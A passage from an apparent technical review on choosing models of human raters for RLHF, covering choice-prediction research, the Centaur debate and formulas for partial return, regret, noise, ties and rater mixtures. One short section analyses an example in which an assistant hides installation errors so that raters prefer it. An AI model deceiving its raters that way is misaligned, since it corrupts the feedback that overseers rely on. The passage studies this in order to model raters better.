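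They therefore collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 choices in 13,006 problems. They set aside a fifth of it for testing and trained networks on different amounts of the rest.

| Share of training data | Problems, approximately | Error removed by the head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

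With about 100 problems, the head start cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all the data, both networks had an error of about 0.0095. More data also changed the ranking of the machine-learning methods. On the 2015 problems, a random forest with inputs based on BEAST had half the error of a neural network with the same inputs. On choices13k, where the inputs were only the numbers that define each problem, the best network had an error of 0.0091 and the random forest 0.0141.

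*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson and colleagues, 2021) looked for new theory in data on this scale. According to Oh and Gobet's summary in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a network trained on about 13,000 problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also learned prospect theory's S-shaped curve, in which extra gains and losses matter less as the amounts grow, without being given it. But the value people gave to a gamble depended on its context, which prospect theory does not allow because it values each option separately. BEAST allows this because its simulated person imagines payoffs from both options together. The large dataset supports part of each theory.

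Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that developers still need theory even when they have a lot of data. Their model, BEAST-GB, which won the 2018 competition, predicted choices on two large datasets more accurately than dozens of behavioral models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. This is compatible with the advantage of pretraining disappearing as data grow. Pretraining only sets where a network begins, and enough data can erase the effect of that starting point, whereas BEAST-GB always uses BEAST's predictions as an input.

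An earlier test by Plonsky and colleagues shows how a theory can help as an input even if it predicts badly alone. They gave a random forest the predictions of five models in turn, for problems with known odds and no feedback. Every model did better as an input to the forest than alone. Deterministic prospect theory, which predicts that everyone will choose the same option, had the largest gain in equivalent number of observations (ENO), from 1.0 to 6.1. The forest could learn from the data that usually most people, not everyone, choose the predicted option. BEAST's ENO rose only from 15.2 to 16.8 but was still much higher than the others'.

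BEAST-GB also predicted choices in experimental settings absent from its training data. According to Plonsky and colleagues, it did so better than "direct empirical generalization", which seems to mean using the choices observed in one experiment to predict those in another. If so, a model that includes some theory can adjust for differences between experiments, which isn't possible with a record of past choices alone.

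### New people and new problems

A new experiment can involve new people, new problems or both. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that the two kinds of change have different effects. The researchers collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Each participant had stated the certainty equivalent of various lotteries, which is the sure amount they considered as good as playing. The researchers compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two "black box" methods that contain no economic theory, a random forest and kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts from the answers given to similar lotteries.

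When the test data came from the same group as the training data, the black boxes were slightly more accurate for most groups. The researchers then trained each model on one group, tested it on another and calculated

$$\text{normalized transfer error} = \frac{\text{error on the new group after training on the old one}}{\text{lowest error of any model fitted to the new group itself}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the move did not worsen prediction. With 44 groups, there are 1,892 ways to pick one group for training and another for testing. Across these pairs, the middle 90% of values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest did much worse in its bad cases.

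For a group that nobody has studied yet, the same ranges carry a weaker guarantee. If there are $n$ groups, training uses $r$ of them, and the range runs between the $(1-\tau)$ and $\tau$ quantiles, the chance that a new group's value falls inside is at least

$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}-1.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, $n = 44$ and $r = 1$, this gives about 81%. The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones, which may be false if researchers run their experiments in unusual places.

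In their bad cases, the random forest and other black boxes predicted poorly because the lotteries were new, not because they had learned the quirks of particular people. When Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the ranges for all the methods became nearly identical. This makes sense for a random forest, which predicts by averaging answers to training examples and has few relevant answers to average when a lottery is unlike any of them. Prospect theory's formula still gives an answer that depends sensibly on the payoffs and odds.

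### Centaur and the shortcut dispute

Language models offer another way to predict choices in many kinds of experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of records from 160 psychology experiments, and called the result Centaur. The records describe 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in ordinary text.

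The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a set of specialized psychological models. Centaur typically assigned a 64% probability to the choice a participant made, and the specialized models assigned it 57%. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

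Each text covers a test participant's whole session, though, so Centaur can use that person's first 49 choices when it predicts the fiftieth. Some of the specialized models also learn from earlier outcomes in a session, but they all used a single set of parameters for everyone. Part of Centaur's lead may come from this difference.

Binz and colleagues also changed the experiments. When a two-stage task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur had a log loss of 0.51 and a specialized model had 0.61. When a task with two options gained a third, Centaur had 0.42 and a specialized model had 0.98. They had no specialized model for questions about logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data, so they compared Centaur with the original Llama. Centaur had 1.65 and Llama had 1.92.

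In a harder test, Centaur played through whole sessions by itself, with its own choices replacing a person's in the text. An early mistake in this kind of test can affect every later choice, whereas in ordinary prediction the person's real choice replaces the mistake at the next step. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 in a two-option task, close to the human average of 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) sets out a similar test for programs meant to stand in for participants.

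Critics soon asked what information Centaur was using. If people in an experiment tend to repeat or alternate their answers, a program could predict those answers from earlier ones without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialized models even when the text contained no task, and that on other tasks it did worse than those models when earlier choices were missing.

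Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two when given only the choices. It also beat them on all four when given a false instruction to choose the letter J every time. Liu and Ding took this last result as evidence that Centaur does not understand instructions.

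The false instruction is poor evidence for that conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the participants never saw that instruction. After a few choices, the text shows a person ignoring it, so a good predictor should ignore it too. The results without instructions are more informative, but Centaur still predicted best with the full text. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought that the critique shifted the burden of proof without refuting the broader research program. Binz and colleagues had not replied to the outlet's questions when the article came out.

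In a broader test, Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller language models on the same data. For eight of the models, they then removed information step by step from the text of 27 experiments. Their measure, retention, is 1 if the model predicts as well as it does with the full text and 0 if it predicts no better than guessing.

| Text given to the model | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
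| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words in place of what participants saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Only earlier choices and the list of allowed responses | −0.26 |

This is consistent with Liu and Ding's view that instructions matter little, but it is strong evidence against the idea that earlier choices are enough in general. However, Oh and Gobet tested smaller models made in much the same way as Centaur, not Centaur itself. The scores below zero suggest that the unfamiliar wording also disrupted the models' predictions, because a model that had only lost information could still score about zero by guessing.

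Their results on new experiments are less favorable to training on human choices. For new participants in familiar experiments, the eight main models had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537, although the largest had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On 18 new experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model not trained on human choices. Centaur is five times the size of the largest of them and may transfer better, but a good score on new participants is weak evidence that a model will predict choices well in new tasks.

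Other critics object to calling Centaur a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, since it proposes no mental mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar complaint but values the Psych-101 data. Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but would use them to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a theory could improve.

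### Lotteries described in words

Most raters of chatbots compare texts, which have no stated payoffs or odds. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) studied choices between lotteries that had payoffs and odds but were described without numbers. A language model wrote the descriptions for 1,000 random problems. One problem offered 1 for sure or a gamble that paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. The gamble is plainly better, because it pays at least 2. But the descriptions praised the sure option for its consistency and recommended the gamble to risk-takers, so a reasonable person who read only the descriptions could pick either.

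Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 choice problems and had them predict the share of people choosing each option in the other 100. About 31 people made a choice in each problem.

| Model | Squared error | Majority choice matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on worded and numerical problems | 0.0110 | 88% |
| GPT-4o trained on worded problems | 0.0121 | 87% |
| GPT-4o trained on worded problems and BEAST's predictions | 0.0123 | 85% |
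| DeBERTa, a smaller language model, trained on worded problems | 0.0162 | 92% |
| Language model playing the part of participants | 0.0170 | 87% |
| BEAST's psychological inputs, as judged from the text by a language model | 0.0395 | 73% |

Sampling noise alone could add up to about 0.008 to these errors, since each observed share comes from only 31 people. With 100 test problems, the differences among the three GPT-4o versions are too small to support strong conclusions. The last model failed much more clearly. The inputs that helped so much with problems stated in numbers were nearly useless here, at least when a language model had to guess their values from the text. BEAST was the only theory Marantz and Plonsky tried, so another theory or a better way of extracting the inputs might still help.

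The order reversed on numerical problems, where BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0094 and GPT-4o had 0.0104, though this test had only 104 problems and both models matched the majority choice equally often. A psychological model's record with gambles therefore justifies including it among the candidate models for raters of text, but not expecting it to predict best.

### What a ranking of rater models depends on

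A developer ranking rater models has to decide whether the best model should predict labels from the same raters or from new ones. A lead that comes from adapting to each rater may be relevant if the same raters will keep working, but it may disappear with new raters, as prospect theory's did. The comparison should also use about as many labels as the developer will have, because a rater model with strong assumptions could beat a flexible one at a few hundred labels but lose to it at 10,000.

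New outputs may be a bigger problem than new raters, since training can lead a policy to produce answers unlike any that raters compared. The closest case here is predicting choices on new lotteries, where the random forest made its worst errors. A flexible model could predict new raters' labels on familiar kinds of answers and still fail on the answers that training produces.

The list of candidate models also needs care. A developer who excludes every rater model that requires simulation may conclude that some feature is essential, as He, Analytis and Bhatia did, only because the comparison omits all the good models without that feature.

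A program like Centaur might predict labels better than any of the candidates, but it could not replace them, because a rater model links labels to reward and Centaur has no term for reward. If a rater usually picks whichever answer appears first, Centaur could use that habit to predict the next label, but we could not tell from that prediction which answer the rater values.

Researchers can still use a program like Centaur to find what a simpler model is missing. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. They used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur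 predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. A new rule that averaged the two considerations scored 71.7.

A developer could search in the same way for pairs of answers whose labels a language model predicts much better than the logistic rule does. If the order of the answers turned out to matter, the developer could add a term for it, so that the fitted reward would no longer include its effect. The developer would need to test the new rule on fresh labels. Binz and colleagues scored their revised rule on choices by the same participants they had looked at before revising it, so its match with Centaur is not yet an out-of-sample result.

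## Drawing up the candidate rater models

The organizers of the choice competitions posted baseline models with their data, so entrants knew what they had to beat. A developer comparing rater models needs baselines too. The developer also has to write each candidate as a rule that turns rewards into a probability for every label the interface allows. Every candidate should use the same kind of reward model. If one has a large reward model and another a small one, a difference in their scores may come from the size of the reward model rather than from how people turn likes and dislikes into labels.

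### Two baselines

The simplest baseline is a coin toss, which gives each option a 50% chance and has a log loss of 0.69. Any useful candidate must have a lower log loss on new labels.

The other baseline needs pairs that several raters have judged. It ignores the outputs and predicts the next label on a pair from the earlier labels on the same pair. The plain share of votes is too confident when the votes are few. If three raters out of three chose A, the share is 100%, and one later vote for B makes the log loss infinite. Adding one imaginary vote to each side avoids this. If $k$ of $n$ raters chose A, the prediction is

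$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which gives 80% after three votes out of three. With dozens of votes per pair, this baseline comes close to the noise floor, and few candidates will beat it. With one or two it is weak. The human data of Knox and colleagues, for example, have 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs, or fewer than 1.5 per pair. The comparison has the same purpose as the equivalent number of observations, since it shows how many raters' votes a candidate is worth.

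### Partial return and regret

In control tasks, raters compare short stretches of behavior, such as clips of a simulated robot. The usual candidate assumes that they respond to the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the stretch. Writing $\sigma(z)$ for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the rule for stretches 1 and 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{1} r - \sum_{2} r\Big).$$

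When a chatbot answer gets a single score, the sum has one term and the rule reduces to the standard logistic rule. A rater who follows it ignores where a stretch began and where it leads. To fit it, a developer needs pairs of stretches that differ in length, at least in tasks that can end early. If every step carries the same penalty and both stretches have three steps, the penalty cancels and the labels contain no information about it. For this reason, Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one stretch ended sooner.

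Their own candidate uses regret, which measures how far a stretch falls short of the best available decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from situation $s$ onward. If actions have certain results, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big], \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

Suppose a vehicle receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches its destination, and both stretches start four steps away. In one, the vehicle drives two steps toward the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away.

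| | Two good moves | Two poor moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best total from the start | −4 | −4 |
| Reward inside the stretch | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the end | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Both stretches have a partial return of −2, so the partial return rule predicts that raters will split 50/50. The regret rule gives the good moves a probability of $\sigma(4)$, or 98%. That figure depends on the units and would be 88% with a penalty of 0.5 per step, so a fair comparison has to fit a scale for each candidate.

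When outcomes are partly random, regret is calculated from the decisions instead of the results. It is the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the steps, where $Q^*$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a_t$ and then acting as well as possible. A lottery ticket that happens to win gives a high partial return, but buying it still adds to the regret if it was a bad bet.

Regret predicted human labels better than partial return in a simulated delivery task, but unlike partial return, it requires the rater to recognize good moves. The developer also needs to know how actions change the situation and must recompute $V^*$ for every reward function tried during fitting. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ from a fixed collection of policies.

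A third candidate contains both of these rules:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(w_1\,\Delta V^*_{\text{start}} + w_2\,\Delta\textstyle\sum r + w_3\,\Delta V^*_{\text{end}}\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value for stretch 1 minus the value for stretch 2. The weights (0, 1, 1) describe a rater who considers where a stretch leads but not where it began. Partial return has weights (0, 1, 0) and regret has (−1, 1, 1). Since the general rule has only three weights, it can show whether raters fall somewhere between the named rules without much risk of overfitting.

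All the versions that use $V^*$ assume that raters judge the future correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe people who don't, by altering the equation that defines the value of a situation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is a possible next situation and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A short-sighted person has a lower $\gamma$. An optimist replaces each probability with one proportional to $P\,e^{\omega(r+\gamma V(s'))}$, where a positive $\omega$ makes good outcomes seem likelier. A person who cares mainly about the best moment replaces the bracket with the larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V(s')$, where $\alpha$ sets how far ahead the person looks for that moment. These formulas describe people who are acting rather than rating, but putting the altered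 values into the regret rule would give candidate models of raters too. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that this is worth trying, because treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse estimates of the reward than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping the initial guess.

### Noise, lapses and ties

These rules treat all raters as equally reliable. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater $s$ a separate multiplier:

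$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s (r_A - r_B)\big).$$

A rater with $\beta_s = 1$ follows the plain logistic rule, a rater with $\beta_s = 0$ answers at random, and a rater with $\beta_s = -1$ tends to pick the worse answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, but only 75% of the time when the multiplier is halved.

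This candidate needs a record of who gave each label, and raters whose work overlaps. Doubling every reward and halving every multiplier changes no prediction, so Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward and every multiplier also changes no prediction. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that a policy trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite of what people want. A developer has to rule out the reversal with outside knowledge, such as the fact that a particular rater is honest.

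Noise may also depend on the prompt. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) estimate a separate noise scale for each prompt. Labels alone can't distinguish a confusing prompt from one with two nearly equal answers, so this candidate model also uses how strongly raters preferred the winning answer.

Lapses are a different kind of unreliability. If a rater answers at random with probability $\varepsilon$, then

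$$P(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Christiano and colleagues assumed that $\varepsilon$ was 10%. Knox and colleagues estimated it from their data, and the log loss of each of their three models stayed the same to three decimal places. This is weak evidence against lapses in general, because they had already removed 93 of their 143 participants for failing a comprehension test or for preferring to drive into a sheep, and those participants were probably the most likely to answer carelessly.

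Shejole and colleagues describe two older rules with the same structure, in which something other than a coin toss replaces the rater's judgment. In Crowd-BT, a rater reports the reverse of the logistic choice with some probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \eta_s\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

In FactorBT, a rater judges the outputs on their merits with probability $g_s$ and otherwise responds to irrelevant features $x$, such as which output is on the left:

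$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = g_s\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-g_s)\,\sigma(b_s \cdot x).$$

The weights $b_s$ describe how the rater responds to each feature. FactorBT suits data where answer order seems to matter, and it requires a record of how the interface displayed each pair. A third rule, BARP, adds a rater's bias toward a group of outputs to the reward difference. If the group is long answers, the rule becomes $\sigma(r_A - r_B + \theta_s(\delta_A - \delta_B))$, where $\delta$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one.

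None of these rules allows a tie. The Rao-Kupper model adds a margin $m$ that one answer has to overcome before a rater will call it better:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - m), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A - m),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a margin of 0.5, raters call two equal answers a tie 24% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, ties fall to 11%. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI systems understand emotion, fits one margin for all raters together with a separate reliability for each. The interface has to offer a tie for this candidate to be testable. Knox and colleagues' interface did, but their models gave ties no probability, so they counted each one as half a label for either side.

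### Raters who keep disagreeing

When half the labels on a pair favor A, the raters might all be unsure, they might be evenly split between firm preferences for A and B, or they might have no preference but be forced by the interface to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous two-way labels can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many labels are collected.

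Asking the same people again helps. If everyone is unsure, a rater who judges the pair twice gives two different answers half of the time, the same rate as two different raters. If raters are firmly split, two different raters still disagree half of the time, but a single rater never changes. In general,

$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where each $D$ is a rate of disagreement and $\tau$ measures how much raters' lasting leanings vary, from 0 if everyone leans the same way to 1 for an even, firm split. Repeats don't reveal forced ties, since an indifferent rater who picks at random looks just like an unsure one. For that, the interface needs a third option. If a share $\alpha$ of responses choose neither answer, and $\mu$ is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, the probabilities are

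$$P(A) = \frac{1-\alpha+\mu}{2}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1-\alpha-\mu}{2}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \alpha.$$

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated labels. The method assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but real raters may remember what they chose and repeat it, which would make noise look like a firm opinion.

If the split is real, a mixture of rater types is a natural candidate. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes $K$ types, each with its own reward $r_k$, whose shares $w_k$ may depend on the prompt $x$:

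$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big).$$

Suppose 60% of raters like warm answers and 40% like blunt ones, with a reward difference of 3 in favor of their preferred style. The first type chooses the warm answer 95% of the time and the second 5%, so the warm answer gets 59% of all labels. A single logistic rule for all raters also predicts 59% if the reward difference is 0.37, but it implies that every rater has only a weak preference. The two candidates make the same prediction for a label from an unknown rater. Their predictions differ only when a rater's earlier labels suggest which type that rater is.

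The mixture therefore needs several labels from each rater. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal even the average of the raters' rewards, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). The mixture may also need richer labels than comparisons of two answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that such comparisons aren't enough to recover the types and that raters must rank at least three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions three-way feedback as another remedy.

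### Gains, losses and hidden facts

Prospect theory did well in predicting choices between gambles, and a version of it already has a place in language model training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gambles in 1992:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0\\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0.\end{cases}$$

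The reference point $z_0$ separates gains from losses, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. KTO drops prospect theory's distorted probabilities because a person reading an answer doesn't see the odds of all the answers the chatbot could have written.

It also replaces the curve with a logistic one that is easier to optimize. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, KTO's implied reward $r$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to write $y$ than the original model was. The value of the answer is

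$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad one.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point is an estimate of how far the new policy has moved from the original model overall, $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two $\lambda$s weight good and bad answers. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each answer rather than a comparison between answers.

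This training objective isn't yet a rater model because it gives no probability for a label. We could make it a candidate by putting the 1992 value function into the logistic rule, so that $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(v(r_A) - v(r_B))$. With the reference point at 0, raters would choose an answer worth 2 over one worth 1 about 70% of the time, and an answer worth −1 over one worth −2 about 87% of the time. The plain logistic rule gives 73% in both cases. A test would therefore need pairs of good answers, pairs of bad answers, and a way to locate the reference point. As Ethayarajh and colleagues prove, comparisons that follow the plain rule can't locate it because they don't determine the reward's zero point. Labels of "good" and "bad" could help. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged KTO by the models it trained, so we don't yet know how well this value function predicts labels.

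Raters may also lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The rater sees only a log $o$ and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. If $G$ is the total reward of the real events, the rule is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o_A] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o_B]\big)\Big),$$

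where each expectation is the average reward given what the rater believes after reading that log.

Suppose a failed installation has a reward of −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden. A rater who reads the clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing went wrong, which has a reward of 0, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The expected reward is −1, so with $\beta = 1$ the rater has a 95% chance of preferring the assistant that hid the error. With full information, the chance would be 27%. To use this candidate, a developer has to know what each rater saw and what the rater believed about what they didn't see. Lang and colleagues take the belief as given, which is a strong assumption about real raters.

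### Preferences that go in circles

If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of one reward to each answer can reproduce all three preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a vector instead of a single number. In two dimensions, the rule is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1),$$

where $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$ are the vectors of the two answers. If three vectors of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next with a probability of 70%, all the way around the circle. Longer lists of numbers allow more complicated patterns. Setting the second number of every vector to the same constant gives back the logistic rule. On data made of cycles, Zhang and colleagues' model was almost perfectly accurate, while the standard reward model did no better than guessing.

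This rule has no reward in it, so it can show how much the logistic rule misses but can't say how good an answer is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the reward and add the circular part to it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + \mathbf{v}_A^{\top}\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{v}_B\big).$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ makes the last term change sign when the two answers are swapped. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector length, there are some cycles for which a rule without the separate reward can't represent an answer that beats every member. Their combined rule can, by giving that answer a large enough reward. The combined rule was more accurate than either part alone on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, with a gain of 1.23% for one small model. A gain that small doesn't suggest that cycles are common in that test.

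A developer can look for cycles only if raters compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, which is rare in reward modeling. Rankings don't help, because a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the rater would have produced one when comparing the same answers in pairs.

### Pairs that separate the candidates

A large test set may not distinguish two candidates that make the same predictions on nearly all of it. In a task with no randomness, partial return and regret agree whenever two stretches start in the same place and both finish the task. Knox and colleagues listed nearly 30 million pairs of three-step stretches and deliberately chose many on which partial return and regret favored different stretches.

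Candidates can also favor the same answer but differ in how often they predict raters will choose it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats noise and lapses as alternative descriptions of a rater who isn't fully committed. Suppose one candidate gives a rater a noise multiplier of 0.7, and another assumes that the rater lapses 20% of the time. On a pair with a reward difference of 2, both predict that the rater picks the better answer about 80% of the time, so pairs like this can't separate them. Now suppose a user asks how many days there are in a leap year, and the two answers are "366" and "A leap year has 400 days." If the reward difference is 6, the noise candidate predicts that the rater picks "366" 98.5% of the time, and the lapse candidate predicts 90%. In 100 labels on pairs this easy, we would expect one or two mistakes under the noise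 candidate and ten under the lapse candidate.

A test set made only of pairs on which the candidate models disagree would exaggerate their failures, as hand-picked gambles did for theories of choice. A developer could collect some pairs at random and others because the candidates disagree on them, and report the results for each group separately.

### Options the rater never considered

Every candidate so far assumes that the developer knows which options the rater chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when that assumption is false. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

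The error enters through the rule for choosing among several options. If $C$ is the set of options that the person considers, the probability of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a rater overlooks the best one. With $\beta = 1$, the rater picks the answer worth 1 about 73% of the time. A system that assumes the rater read all three predicts this choice only 24% of the time. After many such labels, it will underestimate the best answer's reward.

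Freedman and colleagues simulated the problem with a person who demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava and a robot that infers the person's reward from the route. They compared the robot's later performance with how it would have performed using the person's real options. In most runs the robot's mistake about those options caused no loss, but some losses were very large. The large losses occurred when the robot's version of the options wrongly included the best route and also left out some of the person's real options. The average loss in those cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's version left out none of the real options.

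The reason is that the chosen route can be the worst one on the robot's list. A person with two bad routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad route and contains only better alternatives, the robot infers that the person wants to go through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice. The advice is based on small simulations of demonstrations, not labels, and the peanut example shows that a large set can also mislead.

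The options a rater chose from are usually clear when two short answers appear on one screen. They are less clear when a rater ranks nine long answers and may have skipped some, or when a developer treats a user's click on one result as a rejection of all the others. A developer who records which answers each person opened can at least leave the unopened ones out of $C$.

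## Collecting labels and setting aside a test set

Every candidate rule turns rewards into probabilities, so a developer needs some rewards to test one. The developer can teach raters a reward and see how they apply it, or let raters judge by their own standards and estimate the reward from their labels.

### Known and unknown rewards

Knox and colleagues recruited raters for their delivery task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and taught them the reward, which they described as money. A van earned 50 dollars by reaching its destination and lost 50 by hitting a sheep. Each step cost 1 dollar on plain road and 2 on brick, a coin was worth 1, and a roadblock cost 1. People drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two of these facts, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

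Because the researchers knew the reward, they could calculate what each rule predicted for every pair. For partial return and regret, they had to fit only the scale of the reward. They used ten-fold cross-validation, as He, Analytis and Bhatia did. A coin toss had a log loss of 0.693, partial return 0.620 and regret 0.573. The general rule with three weights did best, at 0.548. Its weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53 for the value of the starting point, 1 for the rewards inside the stretch and 0.94 for the value of the end point. The regret rule's weights are −1, 1 and 1, so these raters considered where a stretch began, but only about half as much as that rule assumes.

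No reward was fitted, so a bad fit can't explain these differences. But the comparison depends on whether the lesson worked. If raters cared more about the sheep than 50 dollars implies, the error would look like a fault in the rater model. The lesson may also have changed how people judge. They practiced earning as much as possible over a whole trip, which could have taught them to consider where a clip leads, as the regret rule does. Knox and colleagues expect training and the interface to influence raters. The design also needs a reward that someone can write down, which developers who use RLHF usually lack.

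If the reward is unknown, raters can judge real chatbot answers by their own standards. But the developer then has to fit a reward along with each rater model, and a flexible reward can make a wrong rater model fit the labels. In the earlier example, a vehicle drives either two steps toward its destination or two steps away. With a reward of −1 per step, the regret model gave a 98% chance that a rater would prefer the steps toward the destination, and the partial return model gave 50%. If the reward is instead 0 for a step toward the destination and −2 for a step away, partial return also predicts 98%. From these labels alone, a developer can't tell whether raters follow regret with a reward of −1 per step or partial return with a reward that depends on direction.

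Restricting the reward reduces this freedom, for example by giving each type of road one fixed value. For chatbot answers, linked comparisons reduce it in a similar way. Suppose 88% of raters prefer A to B, and 88% prefer B to C. The plain logistic rule gives a reward gap of 2 for each pair, so it predicts that 98% will prefer A to C. A rule with a 10% lapse rate gives gaps of about 2.5 and predicts 94%, because some raters would still answer at random. If nobody compares A with C, both rules fit the data perfectly. A developer who wants to compare rater models should therefore pay raters to judge every pair in some sets of three or more answers, even though separate pairs would cover more prompts.

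### What can be new in the test set

The developer next has to decide which labels to set aside for testing. The claim that a good score supports depends on what is in the test set but not in the training data.

| New in the test set | How to split | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | At random | Predicting another vote on familiar pairs from familiar raters |
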